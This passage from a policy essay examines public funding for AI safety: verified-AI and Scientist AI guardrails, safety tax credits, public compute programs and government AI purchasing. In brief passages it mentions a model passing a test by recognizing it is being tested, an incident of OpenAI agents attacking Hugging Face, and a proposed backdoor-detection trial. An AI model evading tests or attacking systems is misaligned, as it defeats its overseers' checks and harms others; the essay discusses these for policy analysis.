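or about one in a hundred. Better proofs would barely change that figure, whereas a better model could. Dalrymple's original plan recognized the difficulty and confined demonstrations to fields that scientists already understand and can predict reasonably well. Ammann expects the burden of trust to shift to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving, and part of the tools money pays for ways to help people audit them.

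### Scientist AI and CLARA

LawZero's design relies less on a complete formal specification. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the organization in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Unlike today's agents, which pursue goals, a Scientist AI would only predict. LawZero bases the design on the idea that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without having preferences about what happens in it.

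People could consult such a system directly, for instance in scientific research, or use it as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes a guardrail in which the predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action is harmful and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. With a 1% threshold, the agent could not delete a set of files if the predictor estimated a 3% chance that doing so would cause harm. No one would need to list every harmful action in advance, but the system would need to understand what counts as harm and give honest, accurate estimates.

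LawZero's case for that honesty is so far mainly theoretical. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a mathematical argument that a predictor could be built without acquiring goals of its own. The argument applies to a real system only if that system's training satisfies the paper's assumptions.

LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It began with 15 staff and about $30 million, enough for some 18 months. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over US$35 million, according to LawZero. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment several times larger. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that this commitment will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

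DARPA's CLARA program funds AI that combines neural networks, which learn from data but are hard to inspect, with automated reasoning, which follows explicit logical rules. A system advising on a patient with several illnesses would have to back its advice with logical steps that a doctor could follow. *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (Almeida, 2026) reports awards of up to $2 million over 24 months and a requirement to release all the software as open source. DARPA planned to make the awards by June 2026, so the projects would run until about mid-2028.

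Only some of this could displace present-day AI. A researcher might use a Scientist AI, or a hospital a CLARA system, instead of a general-purpose agent. The guardrail is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney. It makes the risky product less harmful, but customers still buy that product and also pay to run a second model that checks each action.

### Would buyers switch?

A utility can replace coal power with solar power because a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produced it. Safer AI designs may have different capabilities from general-purpose agents, and a price subsidy does little to close that kind of gap.

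Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general-purpose agent does work worth $100 to a company and costs $20, while a safer system does work worth $60 and costs $25. The company gains $80 from the agent and $35 from the safer system. Even if the government made the safer system free, the company would gain only $60 from it, so it would stay with the agent.

The result changes if the company bears the cost of accidents. If it expects the agent's mistakes to cost it $30, its gain from the agent falls to $50, and a subsidy of just over $15 would make the safer system the better choice. A safer design therefore doesn't have to match the agent on every measure, but it needs customers who lose money when AI fails. Dalrymple looked for such customers, and his criteria favored fields where AI was too unreliable to be used at all. In those fields, though, a verified system would at first replace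 human operators or older software, not general-purpose agents, which would still be used elsewhere.

He also argued that a substitute could matter even if it were much weaker. If the leading developers and governments agreed to use very powerful AI only inside verified systems, buyers couldn't choose an unsafe alternative. In his simplified game-theory model, such an agreement becomes rational if the safe route takes less than 15 years and delivers more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. This resembles the "green vortex," in which a cheaper substitute makes a restriction easier to accept. But the 5% figure assumes an agreement, and ARIA now thinks one is less likely to come in time. Without an agreement, the safer system has to win customers in the open market.

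Some AI safety researchers doubt that governments can steer an industry toward a safer technology that is less competitive. They point out that plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones, which benefited elephants, mostly because plastic was cheaper. They think solar power spread for the same reason, and that money for safer designs would do more good if spent on safeguards for existing models or on enforcing limits on them.

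The usual reply is that solar power was expensive at first. Governments bought panels for satellites when hardly anyone else could afford them, and in the 2000s Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. This support paid for much of the early production that lowered costs as manufacturers gained experience. It is hard to establish how much prices would have fallen anyway, but it is also hard to see who else would have bought so many expensive panels.

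The reply is weaker for AI. Proofs have become far easier to produce, much as solar panels became cheaper, but mainly because of progress in general-purpose models, which private companies paid for. ARIA's tools may speed this up, and ARIA hopes that frontier developers will train future models on them. If they do, public money will also have improved the general-purpose models that a safer design would have to beat.

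## Tax credits for safety research

ARIA chooses each project it funds. Two American proposals would instead let AI companies choose their own safety research and recover part of the cost through their tax returns. The companies would do this research on the kind of models they already sell, so the policy wouldn't depend on customers switching to a different product.

### The 25% credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a credit equal to 25% of a developer's spending on qualifying research. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish the findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy for managing risk as its models become more capable. The Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the program, which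 would expire after ten years.

The eight qualifying areas are AI security, alignment with human values, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. The list is broad, and research on human-AI collaboration, for instance, could prevent accidents or simply make a better product.

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, illustrates the formula with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research:

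0.25 × $40 million = $10 million

Haykel then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which is worth much less than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income cuts it by $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate, or about 5% of the research spending.

Americans for Responsible Innovation planned to ask Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill, Axios reported. The resulting law, which also cut back the IRA, did not include the credit. As of September 2025, no legislation linking tax breaks to AI security audits had advanced beyond the proposal stage, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The group has since published a broader plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Haykel co-wrote. The plan relies on binding federal standards and government examiners and contains no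 tax credit.

### What $60 million of new research would cost

Suppose a developer raises its qualifying spending from $200 million to $260 million. (The figures in this example are invented.) Congress could apply a 25% credit to the increase or to the whole amount:

- On the increase: 0.25 × ($260 million − $200 million) = $15 million
- On the whole: 0.25 × $260 million = $65 million

The developer does the same $60 million of new research either way. Under the second formula, the government pays more than that research cost.

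The proposal resembles the second formula. Last year's spending determines whether a developer qualifies, but the memo applies the 25% to "qualifying investments," and Haykel's example applies it to all $40 million. Haykel writes that requiring developers to exceed last year's spending ensures that the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidizing existing work. But in the example above, $50 million of the $65 million would go to research at last year's level. A developer that raised its spending from $200 million to $201 million would receive about $50 million, while one that stayed at $200 million would receive nothing.

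Beyond that threshold, both formulas pay 25 cents for each additional dollar of research. Both also reward uneven spending. A developer that spent $260 million every year would earn no credit after the first year. One that alternated between $200 million and $320 million would spend the same amount on average, but every second year it would collect a credit of $30 million under the first formula or $80 million under the second. Comparing each year's spending with the average of several earlier years would reduce this advantage.

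An increase in spending also doesn't prove that the credit caused it. If the developer would have reached $250 million without any credit, the policy caused only $10 million of new research. Each additional dollar of research would then cost the government $1.50 under the first formula and $6.50 under the second. AI companies have been growing quickly, so their safety budgets could rise every year without a credit. Auditors can check a company's actual spending on its tax return but can't observe what it would have spent otherwise.

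In Tsoy's market model, subsidies raise safety investment and profits but require public funds. A 25% rate may still be too low for research that mostly helps competitors. In the earlier example, a technique costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. The credit lowers the first developer's cost to $7.5 million, still more than the technique is worth to it. The rate would have to reach 60% for the developer to break even. Requiring publication spreads the benefit to the other four but gives the first developer no more reason to do the work.

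### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for safety research. If a developer's system later proved unsafe, the government could recover the earlier tax benefits and spend them on public safety research. They also propose credits for customers who buy secure AI products.

The abstract of a 2025 draft, posted on TaxProf Blog, listed escalating tax penalties as one of four mechanisms, but the published abstract does not. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, says it would reward spending on alignment research, staff training in secure design, testing against deliberate attacks, and work on making AI decisions understandable. Its proposed categories would start out broad, in a form officials could verify, and become more refined as the field matured.

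The rules for checking claims matter most, because developers would decide which of their projects to call safety research. Arbel says the article includes attestation and audit mechanisms to check these claims. An attestation is a formal statement, from a company's officers or an outside examiner, that a claim is accurate. According to an automatically generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the IRS would use its experience with research claims, developers would have to keep detailed safety documentation, and officials would refer to emerging industry benchmarks.

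The IRS has relevant experience from administering the existing federal research credit, which requires a company to show that it faced technical uncertainty and ran experiments to resolve it. But training a more powerful model meets that test as easily as making one safer. Documentation would help an auditor see what a team did, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the work was safety research.

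Taking back credits would give developers only a limited reason to be careful. A company that had claimed $15 million would have to return at most $15 million, which is little compared with the cost of a major accident. Officials would also have to establish that a failure was serious enough to trigger repayment.

### The orphan drug precedent

Both authors cite the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a model. It subsidizes drugs for diseases too rare to attract much private investment, generally those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The act offered a tax credit for half the cost of testing such a drug in patients, and Congress reduced the credit to a quarter in 2017. The act also offered grants and barred regulators for seven years from approving a competitor's version of the drug for the same disease.

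Arbel credits the act with creating a category of medicine that the market had largely abandoned, and notes that regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the following decades. He argues that AI safety has a similar problem. Drug companies had plenty of money, and the tax credit changed where they spent the next dollar. OpenAI likewise could have kept its public promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power, but by Arbel's account the team received only 1% to 2%.

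The number of approvals doesn't isolate the effect of the tax credit, because the seven years of protection began at the same time and biotechnology improved over the same decades. Better evidence comes from the economist Wesley Yin's 2008 study of new clinical trials, which found a lasting increase for the more common of the rare diseases but a more limited response for the rarest. The act therefore prompted new research, mostly where a company could still expect a reasonable number of customers. If AI developers responded in the same way, a safety credit would increase research on problems that paying customers notice, such as unreliable answers, more than research on preventing catastrophes.

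Companies also stretched the definition of a rare disease. Some obtained orphan status for narrow uses of drugs that already sold widely for common conditions. In March 2020 Gilead obtained it for remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19, because fewer than 200,000 Americans had caught the disease by then. Within days, after public criticism, the company asked regulators to withdraw the status.

These disputes arose under a rule based on counting patients. Regulators also test whether an orphan drug works before anyone can sell it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that AI safety has no comparable endpoint, according to Narotzki, but they argue that waiting for perfect measures would favor capability research.

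### Developers that owe little tax

A profitable company such as Google could claim the full $15 million in the example above for its safety team's work. A start-up with losses owes no tax, so it would have to carry the credit forward until it made a profit. If that took five years, and the start-up discounted future money at 10% a year, the credit would be worth about $9 million today.

Recent tax changes can leave AI developers with less tax for a safety credit to offset. According to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, immediate deductions for domestic research and full first-year write-offs for short-lived equipment are now permanent. A developer that spends heavily on researchers and computers can use both to reduce its taxable income. The research deduction also treats safety and capability work the same, so it gives developers no reason to prefer safety.

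In a footnote, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers operating at a loss. With a refundable credit, the government pays a company cash when the credit exceeds its tax bill. Israel adopted a refundable research credit in April 2026, with rates of 25% to 30% for some companies, according to EY's *Israel publishes incentives law for R&D activities* (2026). Another model is the IRA's rule letting clean-energy developers sell their credits. Under either arrangement, a mistaken or dishonest claim would cost the government more, because even a company with no tax bill could turn the credit into cash.

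Much of the money from a safety credit would pay for computing. The existing federal research credit covers some rented computing, but not when the company claiming the credit is a computer's "primary user." In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to update this rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request because modern research often needs reserved machines. A safety credit would need its own rule, which would be harder to enforce because a developer can use the same chips to test one model for dangerous behavior and then to train the next. If the Treasury agrees to OpenAI's request, the existing credit will also cover more capability research, and a safety credit will do less to shift the balance toward safety.

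### Telling safety research from capability research

Some research improves both safety and capability, so even the best-designed audit would face difficult cases. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they don't fully understand, began as a safety topic. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers increasingly used the term for training methods that made models better at mathematics. A developer could reasonably claim a credit for this work under "alignment," and taxpayers would then help pay for a more capable model.

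Ren and colleagues examined how often benchmarks sold as measures of safety actually measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capabilities score that accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

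| Benchmark | What earns a higher safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, a task used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding a conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
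| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Paying for higher scores on these would reward developers for making models more powerful and buy improvements that were probably coming anyway. A subsidy is more likely to buy additional progress on the benchmarks where more capable models did worse.

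The choice of formula can move a benchmark from one group to the other. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One measure of calibration had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% on the same test because it also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly. A tax credit based on the Brier score would mostly subsidize gains in accuracy.

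The study also warned that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A tax credit would give companies the same reason.

Newer studies of later models find that safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias benchmark correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other measures of bias, and its score was often the only bias result developers reported for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had warned about part of the same benchmark two years earlier.

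Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Models' scores on the main measure also correlated strongly with their scores on a common test of general knowledge (0.76), but the share of harmless records they correctly recognized did not (0.16).

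The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models on the AgentHarm test but recognized the fewest harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm scores a model by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a weak model can look safe because it can't do the task. If the IRS accepted industry benchmarks as evidence, a developer could choose whichever one made its work look best.

Still, some safety research is distinct from capability research, and a tax credit could fund it if officials can identify it. Wang and colleagues found that models with better AgentHarm scores also tended to resist jailbreaks, even after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, though with a wide margin of error (0.17 to 0.97). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially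 more than greater general ability would have.

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research the most serious objection to these subsidies. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to capability work would be "economically irrational," especially given the risk to a company's reputation.

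This reply is fairly convincing on the fear that the credit would speed up dangerous research. If a developer would have funded a project anyway, calling it safety work wastes public money but adds little risk. The reply is less convincing about the waste, because relabeling doesn't require an elaborate scheme. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on safety and 20 times as much, $4 billion, on capability, a ratio toward the low end of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's estimate. Relabeling 1.5% of the capability budget as safety would raise reported safety spending by $60 million. The developer would collect $15 million or $65 million, depending on the formula, without doing any new safety research.

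Reputation offers limited protection because tax returns are confidential. The requirement to publish findings would help outsiders judge whether the research was useful, but not how much of the claimed spending went into it. A narrower credit, covering only bills from outside testers, would be easier to audit but would miss most of the exploratory research that the market undersupplies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers public grants essential for that kind of research. A grant officer would also have to tell safety research from capability research, but could read the proposal and reject it before spending any money.

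## Public computing power for safety research

Instead of giving researchers money, governments can also pay for AI computing power and allocate it to them, which is called public compute. The usual recipients are university scientists, who may have an idea for making AI safer but can't afford to try it on a large model. Additionality is less of a worry here than with a tax credit, because few of these researchers could buy much computing on their own.

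Public compute is also easy to count. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and one GPU running for an hour supplies a GPU-hour, much as a solar farm supplies kilowatt-hours. But a researcher can use a GPU-hour to study safety, study crop disease or make models more capable.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and 28 outside partners, mostly companies. It aims to speed up AI research, train people, widen access to computing and "advance AI interpretability, security and trust." Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

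Companies donated much of the computing power. NSF lists $30 million in support from the chipmaker NVIDIA, most of it time on NVIDIA's cloud computers, and $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud. Another partner offered a million GPU-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is enough to keep

1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114 chips

running for a year.

Researchers apply for computing time rather than cash. They submit a form and a three-page request, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. Those who apply by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of the next month. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and a full research allocation about twelve. One option provides at least four NVIDIA DGX servers, which typically hold eight chips each, for at least a month. Recipients must make their results public.

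By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. NSF's totals do not separate safety projects from the rest. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists among the pilot's successes a model that identifies farm pests and software that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

Judging roughly by the partners' pledges, little of the program is reserved for safety. The pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million. Only one of them, up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI, or less than 2% of the total, was specifically for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Safety's share of projects may be higher, because researchers can use the other donations for safety work too.

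GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF kept it going and in September chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations center. The operations center will get $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written on behalf of the winner, confirms both figures.

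The money will pay for a national web portal, user support, training and coordination. NSF's call bars the center from buying or running the computers that researchers use, so NAIRR will still depend on donations and on machines that other public programs pay for. Congress could fund a full-scale NAIRR, but it had not authorized one when NSF announced the competition, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*.

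### What $7 million a year would buy

Suppose the center could spend its whole annual budget on renting chips at $3 an hour. (The price is only an illustration.) Running one chip all year would cost

$3 × 8,760 = $26,280

so the budget would cover

$7,000,000 ÷ $26,280 ≈ 266 chips

At $2 an hour it would cover about 400.

The largest technology companies spend far more. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is as much as $740 billion, or $84 million an hour, which would cover the center's annual budget in five minutes.

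A fairer comparison is with everything NSF spends on AI research. NSF's *Super Intelligence* (a September executive order told the agency to use that term) puts this at over $700 million a year. The four companies plan to spend about a thousand times as much. Neither figure is purely for AI computing, since the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and NSF's includes researchers' salaries.

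This gap affects some research more than others. A team with 32 chips for a month can retrain a small open model and study how its behavior changes, but it can't train anything close to a frontier model to check whether the same changes occur.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that the UK government put £250 million into the first stage of a national computing program centered on supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol, and pledged more than £1 billion to expand it. Like NAIRR, the program serves research of all kinds.

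### Three programs with safety among their aims

| Program | What it offers | Share intended for safety | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with cloud computing and model credits available | All | 60 projects funded; closed to new applications |
| AI Forge (US) | One-year university projects, capped at $1.5 million each in the first round, with computing on top | All, with a focus on national security | No active projects as of August 2026 |
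| CalCompute (California) | A proposed public cloud | Undecided | Left out of the state budget; report due January 1, 2027 |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on making AI systems follow human intent and remain under human control. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round. The 60 winners share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

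Reviewers assessed every proposal for relevance before making any awards, so the institute can direct computing toward safety in a way that NAIRR does not. Some winners may need very little computing. For example, one team of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and what those systems should remember or forget.

The UK AI Security Institute had promised another round for summer 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it has since closed applications and considers a similar program unlikely this year, but expects to offer other academic grants.

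DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three subjects: interpretability, resistance to deliberate attacks, and AI control (preventing a system from doing harm even if it tries to). The first round's $1.5 million cap covers labor and overhead, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Teams estimate their computing needs separately, with no fixed limit. The organizers have given figures for individual projects but no overall budget.

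California's 2025 AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, called for a plan for CalCompute, which the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, describes as a "fully owned and hosted" cloud with staff to run it and help its users, located within the University of California if possible. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state left the project out of its budget in May, and that an independent group, with the responsible agency's approval, assembled the consortium that is writing the plan. The nonprofit behind the plan, also called CalCompute, has sought donations to pay for the work.

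In November the state agency recommended using CalCompute to give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems. To help fund this research, it proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay outside organizations to check their models. Developers would help pay for research into their own products but would not choose who does it. But the consortium's director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that safety oversight was "such a small aspect" of the project, which he sees mainly as a way to give communities some control over AI. If the legislature funds CalCompute, safety researchers will have to compete with many other users.

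### What computing power cannot supply

A researcher who buys access to a closed model can usually only send it text and read the reply, which can show that an answer is false but not what happened inside the model. Interpretability research also requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). With these, researchers can look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model gives a false answer despite having the information to answer correctly. They can then suppress that pattern and see whether the answers become more honest.

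More computing power doesn't give researchers access to the weights of the strongest models, which their developers keep secret. Researchers with NAIRR time can download an open model such as Meta's Llama and examine all of it, but what they find may not hold for a more capable closed model. AI Forge might eventually do better, since *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* describes a plan to combine university research with the computing power and capabilities of frontier companies. However, the program's first round relies on cloud computing and model credits, and such credits don't normally include access to a model's weights.

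Outside investigators may also depend on the company they are investigating. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. This was 40% of what OpenAI had offered for safety-related research in the whole NAIRR pilot. A public program could have paid for the credits and removed one possible source of influence. METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see anything the company doesn't sell.

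Safety research also needs people, because computer time is of little use to a laboratory that can't pay anyone to design the experiments. According to Granted's guide, NSF cut the number of graduate fellowships it expects to award from nearly 2,600 to 1,500 while it was expanding access to computing.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents let each researcher use more computing power. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and summarize the results, work that a laboratory would once have hired people to do. Most of an agent's cost is the computing it uses, so spending shifts from salaries to chips.

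The computing allowance in ARIA's cybersecurity program, described earlier, would come to £1.3 million over a full year for a team of two to four people. That is between £325,000 and £650,000 per person, well above a typical researcher's salary.

The speed at which people can check the agents' work limits how much computing safety research can use. As an invented example, suppose each experiment uses $100 of computing and a researcher has 1,800 hours a year for checking. If an experiment takes two hours to check, the researcher can oversee 900 of them, which use $90,000 of computing. If better tools cut the time to 15 minutes, the researcher can oversee 7,200, which use $720,000. Any computing beyond that would produce unchecked results. Better agents therefore make public computing more valuable only if checking also gets faster.

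A public cluster would provide only part of the benefit, because the developers of the most capable closed agents don't let customers run them on their own machines. Researchers need credits to use those agents, and a government that buys the credits is paying the companies whose models it wants outsiders to examine.

### Could public compute speed up capability?

General research computing can also help make AI more powerful. NAIRR's first stated goal is to accelerate AI, and NSF presents the program as a way to strengthen American competitiveness. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might not want the government to pay for this computing at all.

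The extra chips alone are unlikely to make much difference. If NSF doubled its AI budget and spent the increase on computing, the increase would equal about 0.1% of what the four companies plan to spend this year.

Ideas are a bigger concern, because a small team can discover something that works at a much larger scale. If researchers with 32 chips find a cheaper way to train models, NAIRR's rules require them to publish it, and a frontier developer can then use it on far more chips. Safety findings spread the same way. The overall effect depends on the mix of projects, and NSF doesn't report how many are about safety.

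A government that mainly wants safety research would get more of it by reserving the computing power for it. If 5% of a general program went to safety (another invented figure), the government would spend $19 on other work for every dollar it spent on safety. Much of that other work may be worth funding for its own sake, as the cancer and farming projects probably are, but a general program would be an expensive way to make AI safer.

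Even a program reserved for safety would fund some capability research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to study an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They hope to make the results of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change in the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt the method, unlike most safety techniques, but it will also let them build more capable models for the same money.

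## Government purchasing that rewards safety

Governments also buy AI for their own use, for instance to answer citizens' questions, search documents and plan military operations. An agency that chooses a safer model takes a sale away from the developer of a less safe one, much as a utility that buys solar power buys less coal power. But that developer can still sell to everyone else, so the effect depends on how much the government buys and what it asks for.

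### Standards, preferences and promises

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about veterans' benefits. One developer bids $10 million, and another bids $10.8 million for a model that did better in independent security tests. If the agency looks only at price, it will buy the first developer's model.

If the cheaper model fails to meet a minimum standard, the agency has to reject the $10 million bid and accept the $10.8 million one. Every developer that wants the contract has a reason to meet the standard, but no reason to exceed it.

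With a price preference, the agency accepts both bids but compares them as if the safer one cost, say, 10% less:

$10.8 million × 0.9 = $9.72 million

The safer model wins, and the agency pays the full price of $10.8 million. It would have lost at any price above about $11.1 million, so this preference caps the premium for safety at about 11%. An agency can also score bids on safety alongside price and quality, which lets it give more credit for larger improvements.

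The third method, an advance purchase commitment, is for products that don't exist yet. The government promises to buy a product at a set price if someone makes one that passes a specified test. Developers bear the cost of failed attempts because the government pays only for products that pass.

### What could a government promise to buy?

Arbel points to Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of a government using its purchasing power to steer private companies. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, if regulators authorized the vaccine. Besides buying doses, the program funded research and manufacturing at several other companies.

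The promise worked because everyone knew what a successful vaccine had to do. Regulators had said they expected it to cut cases, or severe cases, by at least 50%. In Pfizer's main trial, 8 people in the vaccinated group caught the disease, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size:

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

Few AI safety products could pass or fail so clearly. The best candidate is probably software with a machine-checked proof, like the components ARIA is funding. A government could publish the exact security property it wants for a widely used program and pay the first team whose proof passes the checker.

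Officials could also promise to buy any tool that reliably finds backdoors in AI models. To test the tools, they could train 200 models, plant a hidden trigger in half of them and keep the list secret. A tool would qualify if it caught at least 95 of the 100 altered models and wrongly flagged no more than 5 of the others. The test would resemble a blinded medical trial, but it would cover only backdoors that officials had thought of planting, whereas Pfizer's volunteers faced the real virus.

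"A model that never deceives its users" would be a poor candidate for government purchasing. There is no agreed test for it, and a model could pass a test by recognizing that someone was testing it.

A government that makes a fixed purchase commitment can also end up paying for progress that would have happened anyway. ARIA was free to cancel its machine-learning grants for that reason, but the government would still owe the money.

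### What American agencies now ask for

Three memoranda from the White House budget office set rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025, M-25-21 told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and maintain human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, protect government data and favor American AI. In December 2025, M-26-04 added contract terms requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, following a presidential order against "woke AI." None of the three memoranda gives safer bids a price preference.

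The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, has since written a standard clause for buying AI. The first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drew on the purchasing memorandum. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have given the government a license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose," regardless of the vendor's own safety policies. GSA pulled back from that license in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. GSA also replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models.

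Companies still objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others about the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final version drops most of the language on bias. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists what it asks for instead:

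- Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty.
- They must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less truthful.
- The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and other qualities, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

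The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation," which lets officials use it before the agency completes formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main multi-vendor contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms.

This is closer to a fairly loose minimum standard than to a reward. GSA has not published a safety score that a model must reach. The seven-day notice applies only to changes, so a vendor that slightly relaxes strong safeguards may have to report it, while a vendor whose safeguards were weak from the start has nothing to report. The notice could still help customers, who often have no other way to learn that a model's safeguards have changed.

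In November 2024 the British government announced a different kind of standard, a free self-assessment called AI Management Essentials. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports that ministers planned to build it into government purchasing in the medium term. A small company could complete the questionnaire without hiring an auditor. But the company would be assessing its own management of AI, whereas GSA's clause at least lets the buyer test the product.

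### The AI Safety Charter and a credit for users

Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter," companies that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research.

Faster clearances could be valuable, since vetting for classified work can take more than a year. But the benefits would go to a company rather than a product, and a company with an excellent research team can still release a badly tested model. Arbel does not say how officials would measure leadership or when a company would lose its place.

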